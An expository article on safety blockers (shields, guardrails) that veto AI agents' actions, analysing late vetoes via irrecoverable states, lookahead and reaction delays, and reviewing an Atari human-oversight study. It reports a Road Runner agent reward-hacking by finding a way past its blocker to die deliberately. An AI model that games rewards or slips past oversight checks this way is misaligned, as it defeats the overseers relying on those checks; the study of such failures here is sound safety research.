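# Vetoes that come too late: when a safety blocker acts after catastrophe has become unavoidable

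## What a blocker does and how its veto can come too late

A blocker is a person or program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and can stop it before it happens. Engineers use blockers when an agent's mistakes could injure someone or cause irreversible damage. Examples include the human driver behind the wheel of a self-driving test car and software that inspects a language-model agent's next command before it runs.

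A blocker can fail by missing a danger. It can also fail through a late veto, in which it correctly detects the danger and blocks the action, but only once nothing the agent could do would prevent the catastrophe.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Much of the work on blockers comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who isn't told the correct angle for the handlebars but tries something, falls, and adjusts.

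The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of the current situation: the position and speed of a car, say, or the picture on the screen of a video game. It then chooses an action, such as braking or moving a paddle upwards. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over the run as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the total from a given step onwards is

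G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Since the total covers all future rewards, an action can earn a good reward at its own step and still be a mistake. Bista gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage from the air. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns the most reward right away, but it drains the battery the drone needs to finish its mission.

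Learning by trial and error is acceptable in a video game but much less so on a road. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and seen the bad result. The paper calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

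A heavy penalty for hitting pedestrians cannot achieve this, because the agent has to hit one to receive the penalty. Saunders and colleagues consider other solutions and find them incomplete. The agent could practise in a simulator, but for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately enough, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent could also start by copying human demonstrations, which is a much safer way to begin, but any deviation from the human's behaviour can still produce unsafe actions, and further trial and error can reintroduce catastrophic behaviour.

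An agent can score well and still be unsafe. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a small grid world without slipping into lava. Without a blocker, it reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. This is a reason to have a blocker outside the agent that can refuse its actions, and to keep it in place after the agent has become good at its task.

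### One cycle

Saunders and colleagues trained a program, which they called a "Blocker", to imitate a human overseer's refusals. Their scheme follows the cycle in its simplest form. At each step, the agent observes the state s and proposes an action a. The overseer, human or program, examines the pair (s, a). If the pair looks acceptable, the action goes through unchanged. If it looks catastrophic, the overseer vetoes the action and sends a safe action a\* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty r\* in place of the reward that a\* would have earned.

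This cycle doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so one blocker can oversee many different agents. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant in which the blocker acts earlier in the step, giving the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from.

Blockers differ in the action they substitute for a vetoed one. The simplest choice is a fixed action, such as "brake" or, in the video game Pong, "move up". *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks the permitted action with the highest estimated value for the task. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains a second policy solely to reduce risk. This recovery policy takes over when the estimated probability of a violation passes a threshold, steers the agent back to safer states, and then returns control.

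Blockers for language-model agents often stop an action without substituting another. *OSGuard* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. When its blocker stops a click or a command, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else from the same state. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses a similar routine for calls to software tools. The agent may revise its plan and retry up to a set number of times, after which the blocker rejects the call permanently and alerts a human.

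Asking the agent to try again works as long as the environment doesn't change in the meantime. A half-completed web form usually stays as it is, but a car at 50 km/h keeps moving, so doing nothing for one step is itself an action that brings the car closer to whatever lies ahead. Saunders and colleagues therefore list, among the conditions for their scheme, an environment slow enough for a human to intervene.

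Designs also differ on whether to penalize the agent. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, see no need to change the reward, because their blocker corrects unsafe actions both during and after training, so the agent never has to act without it. However, if the agent proposes a swerve and the blocker brakes instead, the agent may wrongly credit the swerve with the reward that braking earned. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends tying the reward to the action that the blocker sent.

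### Names for the same device

Several fields developed this device separately and gave it different names. Alshiekh and colleagues call it a shield, a word they took from earlier work on systems that respond continuously to their surroundings. Control engineers call it a safety filter or supervisory control, and software researchers call it runtime enforcement or a runtime monitor. People who build language-model agents call it a "guardrail", which *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines as a monitor that inspects a proposed action and blocks it, rewrites it or passes it to someone else before it runs. In a self-driving car, a human safety driver has the same role and takes control when they expect the system to perform badly.

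From here on, "blocker" refers to all of these. "Monitor" means only a system that raises an alarm without interfering with the action, which is a narrower sense than in some of that literature.

### The late veto

A veto can also come too late outside machine learning, as in the driving lesson behind *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English Court of Appeal case. Mrs Weston, a learner, panicked after a bend and did not straighten the wheel. According to e-lawresources' summary of the case, her friend Mr Nettleship, who was teaching her, pulled the handbrake and tried to correct the steering, but he could not do so in time. The car mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, and Nettleship fractured his knee.

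He was right about the danger and chose an ordinary response, but he had too little time left for it to work. Every intervention, such as pulling a handbrake, has a last safe intervention time, which is the latest moment at which it still prevents the catastrophe. A veto after that moment is late, even if the judgement behind it is sound. The run passes the point of no return at that same moment if no better intervention exists, and later if one does. It then enters an irrecoverable state, in which the catastrophe has not yet happened but every available course of action leads to it.

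Alshiekh and colleagues give a starker example, in which a car is heading for a cliff. The system has to slow the car long before it reaches the edge, and so long before a sensor could detect anything abnormal, such as a fall. A blocker that waits for clear evidence of the disaster will act too late to save the car.

How far ahead a blocker must look depends on the catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can still avert it by changing course just before it would have happened. A blocker that considers only the next state can deal with these. They note that driving has both locally avoidable catastrophes and ones that are not. A car creeping towards a wall at walking pace can stop at nearly the last moment. At motorway speed, the car must brake while the wall is still some way off, so a veto one step before the impact changes almost nothing.

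The blocker usually responds to a dangerous action by sending a safe one instead, but by then no safe action exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says the designer has to prepare a separate fallback for this case, such as braking, landing, or whichever action carries the least risk. The fallback may make the crash less severe, or even avoid it if the blocker's model was too pessimistic, but the blocker's mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

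Late vetoes create another problem if the agent is still learning. The penalty follows the agent's last proposal before the crash, although an earlier action settled the outcome. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn from such penalties by gradually lowering its estimates of the value of the states that led up to them, but this takes repetition, and each repetition involves another catastrophe when vetoes come too late.

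### Late vetoes and three other failures

Other blocker failures can look like a late veto from the outside. The table separates them by what the blocker decided and whether the catastrophe was still avoidable at that step.

| Failure | The blocker's decision | Could the catastrophe still be averted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late veto | Correctly refuses a catastrophic action | No | Catastrophe |
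| Missed danger | Lets a catastrophic action through | Yes | Catastrophe |
| Bad substitute | Correctly refuses the action, then sends the wrong replacement | Yes | Catastrophe |
| False alarm | Refuses an action in a run that would have ended well | No catastrophe was coming | Lost time or progress |

A blocker misses dangers when its information is bad. It can keep an agent out of every state that its model labels "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system has classified the object ahead correctly. If the model labels a harmful state as harmless, the blocker lets the agent enter it. Better sensors, better models and more labelled examples all help prevent this.

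A blocker provides a bad substitute when it detects the danger in time but replaces the blocked action with another harmful one. For example, it might stop a drone from turning towards a building but order it to land on a busy road. Saunders and colleagues used a replacement rule that can lead to either a bad substitute or a late veto. After a veto, the agent chooses again, and the blocker always allows the action it rates least likely to be catastrophic, so the agent never runs out of moves. If the rating is wrong and a better action was available, the agent has received a bad substitute, but if every action led to the catastrophe, the veto was late.

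A blocker can also make the opposite mistake from a late veto, raising false alarms by refusing too readily. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), classical shields refuse every action that could lead to a bad state with any probability above zero. When the risk is tiny, nearly all the runs that such a shield interrupts would have ended well. These refusals slow the agent and sometimes keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

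A blocker can veto too late even when it does its task correctly. At some earlier step, it let through the action that made the catastrophe unavoidable, but this counts as a missed danger only if its task was to look that far ahead, and often it was not. Suppose a blocker's task is to refuse any action that causes a collision at the next step. It allows a car's fast approach to a wall, which causes no collision at the next step, and refuses the final metre, which does. Both decisions are correct, so more training examples of the same kind would only reinforce those decisions. To prevent the crash, the designer has to make the blocker assess what the car will still be able to do after the action.

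The boundary between a late veto and a bad substitute is less firm, because it depends on which controls the blocker has. Suppose a car's emergency system brakes too late to stop before an obstacle, when swerving would still avoid it. The system chose a bad substitute if it also controls the steering, but its veto came too late if it controls only the brakes.

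## States from which no action avoids the catastrophe

To identify a late veto, we have to work out what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, illustrate the difficulty with two cars and a pedestrian. One car is so close and fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately, while the other still has room to slow down. Neither has hit anyone yet, so a rule that checks only for collisions classifies both as safe.

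### Definitions

Suppose for now that chance plays no part, so that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Let C be the set of catastrophic states, and let T(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. A state s outside C is

- recoverable if at least one endless sequence of actions, starting from s, keeps the run out of C forever;
- irrecoverable if every sequence of actions, starting from s, leads into C sooner or later.

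An irrecoverable state cannot lead back to a recoverable one, because the actions leading back would begin a sequence that avoids the catastrophe. A run therefore moves from a recoverable state to an irrecoverable one at most once, and the action that causes this move is the fatal one, even if the catastrophe happens many steps later.

Thomas and colleagues ask the designer to specify only C, not the irrecoverable states, since marking those would require knowing how the system moves. Once C and T are fixed, the irrecoverable states follow from them. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fast car on a slippery surface, which may hit an obstacle despite braking as hard as it can. On dry asphalt, the same car at the same speed and distance might stop. The surface changes which states are irrecoverable, even though the definition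 of a collision stays the same.

Calling a state recoverable means only that catastrophe can still be avoided. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) describes a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse. If it keeps moving it will hit something, but it can stop and stay where it is. A collision is therefore not inevitable, and the car's state is recoverable even though it will fail at whatever it was sent to do.

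### Working backwards from the catastrophe

The definition of an irrecoverable state refers to endless sequences of actions, which nobody can check one by one. A backward computation avoids this. It starts with the catastrophic states and adds every state whose actions all lead into the set:

B₀ = C

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ together with every state s for which T(s, a) is in Bₖ for all available actions a

The computation stops when a round adds no new states. If there are finitely many states, it must stop, because every earlier round added at least one.

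The added states are exactly the irrecoverable ones. Every action from a state added in round 1 leads straight to the catastrophe. Every action from a state added in round 2 leads to the catastrophe or to a round-1 state, and so on, so each added state is irrecoverable. A state that was never added has at least one action leading to another state outside the set, which also has such an action, so an agent that always chooses one of these actions stays out of C forever.

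LaValle describes the same step in words, using the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, the plane may be unable to avoid a crash. If so, every state inside the cave belongs to the region of inevitable collision, as does every state outside it from which the plane cannot avoid flying in.

Tan and colleagues call a state k-irrecoverable if it must end in a violation within k steps, whatever the agent does. The smallest such k is the number of the round in which the backward computation adds the state. It is also the largest number of steps for which the agent can put off the catastrophe, so a run can already be beyond saving that many steps before the catastrophe happens.

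### A sled and a cliff

A sled approaching a cliff illustrates the failure. The sled is d cells from the edge and moves at speed v. At each step it either coasts, which keeps its speed, or brakes, which lowers its speed by 1 (a stopped sled stays stopped). It then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. If d reaches 0 or less, the sled falls.

The best way to save the sled is to brake at every step, since this leaves it both slower and further from the edge than coasting would. From speed v, it then travels

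(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

cells before it stops. The sled can be saved only if d is greater than v(v − 1)/2. At speed 4 this means more than 6 cells.

The backward computation gives the same answer. The table shows which distances each round adds, for speeds up to 4.

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | none | none | none |
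| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | none |

From speed 4 and distance 5, for example, braking brings the sled to speed 3 and distance 2, and coasting brings it to speed 4 and distance 1. Round 1 already added both of those states to the set. Since both actions lead into the set, round 2 adds the state with speed 4 and distance 5.

Now suppose the sled starts at d = 20 and v = 4, and the agent always coasts. A one-step blocker vetoes the agent's action only if the next state would be a fall.

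| Distance | Cells left if the sled brakes from here on | Next coast leads to | One-step blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 16 | permits |
| 16 | 10 | 12 | permits |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | permits |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | permits |
| 4 | none, it falls | 0 | vetoes |

The fatal action is the coast from d = 8 to d = 4. If the sled had braked at d = 8, it would have moved to d = 5, then 3, and stopped two cells from the edge. The blocker permits the coast because d = 4 is not a fall. One step later, it vetoes for the first time and brakes instead, which brings the sled to d = 1 at speed 3. From there, coasting takes the sled to −2 and braking takes it to −1, so it falls either way.

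A learning system that studies this crash can easily blame the wrong action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) proposes a blocker that keeps a list of catastrophic mistakes, each a pair of a state and an action, and forbids the agent to repeat them. In the paper's example, both actions available in each state of a chain lead to the next state, and the last state is unsafe. An agent may notice that the final transition is dangerous, but the mistake was the action that brought it into the chain. If the sled's list contains only "coast at d = 4", the next sled brakes there and falls one step later. The list needs "coast at d = 8" to prevent the fall. The paper suggests finding such entries by running a simulator backwards from the accident to the action that made it unavoidable, or by asking experts, as aviation authorities do after a crash.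 Its experiments assume that the agent is told which of its actions were catastrophic.

### How far ahead the blocker has to look

Suppose a blocker looks ahead n steps, counting the proposed action as the first, and vetoes the action if every continuation leads to the catastrophe within those n steps. With n = 1, this is the one-step blocker. With n = 2, it still permits the coast from d = 8, because coasting and then braking leaves the sled at d = 1, not yet over the edge. With n = 3, it vetoes the coast in time, because the sled would fall even if it braked twice afterward.

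At speed 4, a three-step lookahead is not always enough. A sled that starts at d = 22 passes through d = 10, and coasting from there takes it to d = 6, where it can last two more steps but falls on the third. The blocker needs a lookahead of four steps to prevent this. In general, a sled at speed v may need a lookahead of v steps, because a sled that is only just beyond saving at that speed takes v − 1 steps to fall. At speed 1, a one-step blocker works perfectly and the catastrophe is locally avoidable. At speed 8, the blocker may need eight steps, and the sled is beyond saving at any distance up to 28 cells.

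The required lookahead thus grows in proportion to the speed, and the required distance grows with the square of the speed. The same holds in continuous time. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, considers a robot on a straight path with maximum deceleration a. At speed v, the robot needs time v/a to stop and travels a distance of v²/2a while braking. LaValle notes that at low speeds the region of inevitable collision is nearly the same as the obstacle itself. The region grows dramatically as the speed increases.

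In these examples, the time the vehicle needs to stop limits how far ahead it is necessary to look. Thomas and colleagues rely on such a limit, assuming that every irrecoverable state must end in a violation within some fixed number of steps H, whatever the agent does. A perfect planner that looks H steps past the next state can then avoid irrecoverable states as well as violations. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption and expect it to hold when the controls are reasonably strong and the set of unsafe states is well behaved.

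If the danger itself moves, there may be no limit to how far ahead the blocker must look. Suppose the cliff crumbles, bringing its edge one cell closer at every step, and the sled has no reverse gear. Every state is now irrecoverable, because the edge eventually reaches even a stopped sled. But a sled that has stopped 1,000 cells away can last 1,000 steps, so no fixed lookahead covers all starting distances. Fraichard analyses the corresponding case for a robot with an object coming towards it at speed w. The robot has to stop and then reverse until it is moving at least as fast as the object, which increases the distance it needs from v²/2a to (v + w)²/2a. If it looks ahead only to some fixed time, it may accept a position from which braking avoids a collision until then but not afterwards. He concludes that a robot must in general reason over an unlimited time, although looking ahead by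 its stopping time is enough when nothing else moves.

A designer who chooses a very long lookahead has to rely on less accurate predictions because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, a learned model feeds its own errors back into its next prediction. In their experiments with simulated robots, they tried lookaheads of 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked slightly better. They did not know the true H, so they could not compare these numbers with it.

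### Detection, decision and execution take time

The sled brakes the moment the blocker tells it to. Real blockers need time to notice the danger, choose a response and put it into effect. If the danger becomes detectable at time t₀, an intervention succeeds only if

t₀ + detection time + decision time + execution time ≤ last safe intervention time

Execution time here means the delay before the substitute action takes effect, such as the time brake pressure takes to build. The last safe intervention time already accounts for the time the car then needs to slow down.

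Suppose the sled's brake takes hold one step after the command. The command then has to come by d = 12, because one given at d = 8 takes effect at d = 4, which is too late. With a delay of two steps, it has to come by d = 16, and with three steps, at d = 20, where the run starts. With four steps, no command given during the run can save the sled. Each step of delay also adds a step to the lookahead the blocker needs, so a blocker with fast judgement and slow brakes can be less useful than one with slower judgement and quick brakes.

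Many controllers can change their commands only at fixed moments, which brings the deadline forward a little more. Braking from speed 4 at d = 7 would still save the sled, but it makes decisions at d = 8 and d = 4, with none in between, so its last chance is at d = 8. Dabadie, Kaynama and Tomlin, in *A Practical Reachability-Based Collision Avoidance Algorithm for Sampled-Data Systems*, address this problem for a ground robot avoiding a moving obstacle. They treat the obstacle as an adversary and look for commands that keep the robot safe until its next decision.

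Designers may also delay the decision on purpose. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that a driver-assistance system must intervene only if necessary, so it waits until a collision is "almost inevitable". The phrase is ambiguous, and engineers have proposed several criteria for it, including the time left until impact. Under another criterion, the system intervenes only when no evasive manoeuvre remains. The intervention is then certainly justified, but it can only make the collision less severe.

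### The boundary depends on the available actions

Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on which actions are available. Suppose the sled also has an anchor that lowers its speed by 2 per step. At d = 4 and speed 4, the anchor brings the sled to d = 2 at speed 2, and using it again stops the sled there. That state was irrecoverable with the brake alone, but now only distances 1 and 2 are irrecoverable at speed 4. The one-step blocker still vetoes for the first time at d = 4, which is early enough to save the sled if the blocker substitutes the anchor rather than the brake.

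Adding an action can shrink the set of irrecoverable states but cannot enlarge it, because the agent is free to ignore the new action. Blockers often control fewer actions than the agent does, so more states may be irrecoverable for them. Calculations of the boundary for a blocker should therefore use the actions the blocker can substitute, not the agent's actions.

LaValle notes that in two dimensions a robot can swerve around a small obstacle, so its direction matters as well as its speed. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and there are limits to how sharply it can turn and climb. In *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024) planned flights in the Swiss Alps for a small drone that had to stay between 50 and 120 metres from the terrain. Where the slope is steeper than the drone can climb, the drone can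 enter a state of inevitable collision long before it hits anything, which makes the error hard for a human operator to correct.

Instead of stopping, the drone flies in a circle. If one lap keeps it within the permitted band, every later lap does too, so only one lap needs checking. The drone's route begins and ends on such circles, and its planner accepts only collision-free paths between them. Every state on the route is therefore recoverable, because the drone can always continue to the final circle. The check is conservative, since a drone that cannot reach a safe circle may still be able to avoid catastrophe some other way.

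### When outcomes depend on chance

Suppose the sled's brake grips only 90% of the time and otherwise the sled coasts. The definitions above are then of little use. If "recoverable" means the agent can avoid the fall with certainty, no moving sled is recoverable, because the brake might fail at every step. If it means the agent has any chance of avoiding the fall, the boundary at speed 4 stays at 6 cells, and even a sled with a very poor chance counts as recoverable.

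A definition with a threshold avoids both extremes. Let W(s) be the highest probability of never reaching the catastrophe that any policy can achieve from state s. The designer chooses a threshold θ and counts s as recoverable if W(s) is above θ. Thomas and colleagues sketch an equivalent definition in terms of failure, calling a state p-irrecoverable if even the best policy has a probability of at least p of reaching a violation. They assume that a violation follows such a state within H steps with probability at least q, which is weaker than assuming that it always does. They left experiments in stochastic environments for later work.

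For the sled with the unreliable brake, the best policy is still to brake at every step. At speed 4, its chance of survival is over 99.9% from d = 20, 99.6% from d = 16, 96% from d = 12, 72% from d = 8 and zero from d = 4. The figure for d = 8 is 0.9³ × 0.99 ≈ 0.72, because the first three attempts to brake must all succeed, and then at least one of the next two must.

With a threshold of 50%, the fatal action is coasting from d = 8, as before. With 95% it is coasting from d = 12, and with 99% it is coasting from d = 16. The sled's physics is the same in all three cases, so the point where a veto comes too late now depends partly on how much risk the designer accepts.

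Chance also weakens the idea of a point of no return, because a sled can pass that point and come back. With a threshold of 95%, the state at d = 8 counts as irrecoverable. But if the brake grips three times in a row, the sled reaches d = 2 at speed 1, where its chance of survival is 99%. A veto at d = 8 is late by the designer's standard but still saves the sled nearly three times in four, so one run that ends well does not show that the veto came in time.

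### When no safe action is left

Many designs fix a default action in advance for irrecoverable states. In Shperberg and colleagues' definition of a shield, the agent chooses among the actions that the shield marks as safe, and a default policy takes over if there are none. This ensures that the agent always has a next action, but does not guarantee that the action leads to a safe outcome.

Similar fallbacks also exist for recoverable states. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022), an exploring agent proposes several actions, and a safeguard policy acts if none of them passes a safety test. The agent is still in a region where the safeguard policy can keep it safe, provided the learned model and the certificate for that region are sound. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues, 2020) notes that some methods for planning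 a car's path may fail to find a solution even when one exists. They therefore need a fallback such as emergency braking, which may not satisfy the safety rules the planner was meant to follow.

The blocker can send the least dangerous action instead of a fixed default. If outcomes depend on chance, this can be the action with the lowest probability of catastrophe, as in the replacement rule of Saunders and colleagues. This rule doesn't help at d = 4 in the original sled example, because both actions are certain to end in a fall.

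The blocker can then choose the action that delays the catastrophe longest. For the sled, this is braking, which postpones the fall by one step. The delay is useful if someone else might intervene.

The blocker can also try to reduce the damage. A sled that brakes twice from d = 4 goes over the edge at speed 2 instead of 4. This makes little difference at a cliff, but the sled would hit a wall with a quarter of the energy. Some roboticists base a safety standard on this idea, called passive motion safety, which requires the robot to be at rest before any collision occurs. A robot can meet this standard among moving people and vehicles whose future paths are unknown, although something may still run into it.

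### Three literatures with one idea

Mathematicians, roboticists and reinforcement-learning researchers have each described the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states. Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the mathematical version in the 1980s as part of viability theory, which studies systems that have to stay within limits, from ecosystems to economies. Its central object is the viability kernel. Aubin (2011), in *Viability Theory*, describes it as the set of starting states from which at least one course of events stays within the limits forever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it for a set K of permitted states as

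Viab(K) = {x in K : some control u keeps the system in K at all times t ≥ 0}

If K contains every state except the catastrophic ones, the kernel consists of the recoverable states, and the rest of K consists of the irrecoverable ones.

Viability is a weaker property than invariance. A set is invariant if every possible course of events that starts in it stays in it, and viable if at least one does (Krivan, 1991). An agent in an invariant set needs no blocker, since nothing it does can take it out. In a set that is only viable, some actions lead out and others do not, so a blocker can keep the agent inside by vetoing the ones that lead out.

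In robotics, Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama proposed the concept of an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows, taking into account how both the robot and the obstacles move. Martin (2016), in *Computing viability kernel with patterns*, treats these states as the complement of the viability kernel. Viability is a broader concept, which *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* applies where a robot must respect several limits on its motion as well as avoid collisions. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that safety among moving obstacles cannot in general be ensured forever, though its method does ensure it in two special cases.

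Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term "irrecoverable states", and Thomas and colleagues credit a 2008 paper by Hans and colleagues with similar definitions. The term excludes states that are already catastrophic, whereas LaValle's region of inevitable collision includes the obstacles themselves.

The definitions also differ in how soon the catastrophe must come. LaValle's definition sets no time limit. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) requires each state to have a finite time limit by which the robot is certain to have collided. Thomas and colleagues assume a single limit for all irrecoverable states, which a blocker with a fixed lookahead needs. If an agent has finitely many actions at each step, LaValle's definition implies a limit for each state but not a single limit for all of them, as the crumbling cliff example shows.

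Work on safe reinforcement learning also differs on whether irrecoverable states exist. Luo and Ma call a state viable if some policy can keep the agent safe from there on, and irrecoverable if it is safe now but not viable. They point out that some earlier work assumed every safe state is viable. Under that assumption, the agent has a safe next action in every safe state, so a one-step blocker with an accurate model never vetoes too late. The sled satisfies this assumption only at speeds 0 and 1.

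## The Atari experiments with human blocking and the catastrophes they left out

A one-step blocker acts early enough if the agent can still avoid every catastrophe at the last moment. When Saunders and colleagues tested their blocking scheme on three Atari games in 2017, they chose catastrophes that met this condition. Their results therefore measure how well a program can copy a human's vetoes when a last-moment veto is enough. For catastrophes that must be averted earlier, the same training method could produce a blocker that copies the human accurately but still vetoes too late.

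### Four and a half hours of oversight

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, because it doesn't matter how often an agent dies while learning to play. The researchers therefore chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic.

- In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, although the ordinary game has no rule against this.
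- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it.
- In Road Runner, a coyote chases the bird that the agent controls. The agent must not lose a life on the first level.

A new agent began to learn each game under human oversight, which lasted about 4.5 hours. Two of the authors, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, slowed the game down, watched every frame and blocked any action that was about to cause the catastrophe. The system stored each frame with the agent's proposed action and a label recording whether the human had blocked it.

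The researchers then paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that works well on images, to predict the human's label from the frame and the action. The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the blocker vetoes any action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold catches more catastrophes but raises more false alarms. Since a single miss meant a catastrophe, the researchers preferred false alarms. Their procedure starts with a very low threshold and raises it gradually until the agent can learn the game.

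After training, the network replaced the human for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. In Pong, it changed every vetoed action to "up". In Space Invaders, it removed the shot from the agent's action and sent the rest. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again after a veto.

### What the blocker achieved

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced the death rate from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

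The researchers also trained agents with a penalty for each catastrophe but no veto. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone gets no new experience of it, and eventually tries entering it again. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

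To test this explanation, they counted how often an agent under the blocker's protection attempted the catastrophe. An agent that was still learning made 0.012 attempts per episode. The rate was higher, at 0.079, when the agent always chose its top-rated action while learning. When they switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.003, and to zero if the agent also always chose its top-rated action. This supports keeping the blocker in place for as long as the agent learns.

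The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents that were not used to train it. These agents had different designs, and the researchers had previously rewarded one of them for entering the forbidden zone. However, the zone is always in the same place on the screen, so the danger is unusually easy to recognise.

### How an agent got past the first Road Runner blocker

The first Road Runner blocker kept deaths very low early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to earn more points by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled agent scores more than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent then discovered that it could move along the top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there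 for the Coyote to kill it.

This position looks different from the others in the game, and the researchers presumed the network misclassified it. They checked the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The first blocker failed because it missed a danger, not because it vetoed too late. It let the agent go to the corner and wait. On the first level the bird can easily escape the Coyote by running away, so a veto while the Coyote was still approaching would have saved the bird.

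The repair also fits this explanation, since corrected labels help a blocker recognize danger. They would not fix a late veto if the labels the overseer considered correct also called for blocking too late. Saunders and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a training set too small for such varied catastrophes and for an agent that kept finding gaps. They do not sort these deaths by cause, so a few could have followed a late veto, but the study reports no such case.

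### Catastrophes the agent could avoid at the last moment

All the catastrophes in the study were meant to be locally avoidable. If the paddle in Pong is about to enter the forbidden zone, moving it up keeps it out. In Space Invaders, blocking the shot is enough. The overseer had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and know one action that would avert it, but did not need any skill at the game.

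This choice let the researchers test whether a network could learn to imitate human vetoes without also having to solve the problem of timing. But an accurate blocker could not be late in Pong or Space Invaders, so the two perfect results there are no evidence that the same blocker would act in time elsewhere.

Saunders and colleagues state which catastrophes they excluded and give an example from Pong itself. Just before the agent loses a point, it often has no move that would save the point, and they write that the critical error came "hundreds of frames earlier". If they had counted a lost point as a catastrophe, the agent, controls and screen images would have been the same, but a veto one frame before the loss would often have been useless. They write that preventing such catastrophes takes much more understanding of the environment.

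Driving involves both catastrophes that are locally avoidable and ones that aren't, and they expect their scheme to be more useful for the first kind. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that even a safety driver in a self-driving car can struggle to notice a problem and intervene in time.

### How a classifier learns to veto late

A classifier that imitates a human also imitates the human's timing. Suppose the catastrophe is losing a point in Pong, and the overseer blocks an action when a miss looks imminent. In this example, with invented numbers, the ball will reach the agent's side at frame 40, and the paddle has to move up 60 pixels to meet it. The paddle can move 2 pixels per frame, but the agent proposes "stay" every time.

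| Frame | Pixels the paddle can still move before the ball arrives | Can the agent still return the ball? | Human's label for "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Yes | Permit |
| 10 | 60 | Yes, but only if it moves up now | Permit |
| 11 | 58 | No | Permit |
| 20 | 40 | No | Permit |
| 36 | 8 | No | Block |
| 39 | 2 | No | Block |

The fatal action is staying still at frame 10. The overseer permits it because the ball is far away and nothing looks wrong. By frame 36 the ball is close and the paddle is clearly in the wrong place, so the overseer starts blocking "stay" and substituting "up". The paddle moves 8 pixels in the remaining four frames and misses the ball by 52 pixels.

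A network trained on this sequence learns to classify "stay" as acceptable at frame 10 and catastrophic at frame 36. If it learns this perfectly, it will veto at frame 36 in the next similar rally, and the agent will lose the point again. Recording more rallies with the same overseer doesn't help, because the new labels have the same timing. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, unless the network happens to give higher scores to the frames around frame 10, which the labels don't train it to do. Testing on held-out frames wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same overseer labels those too.

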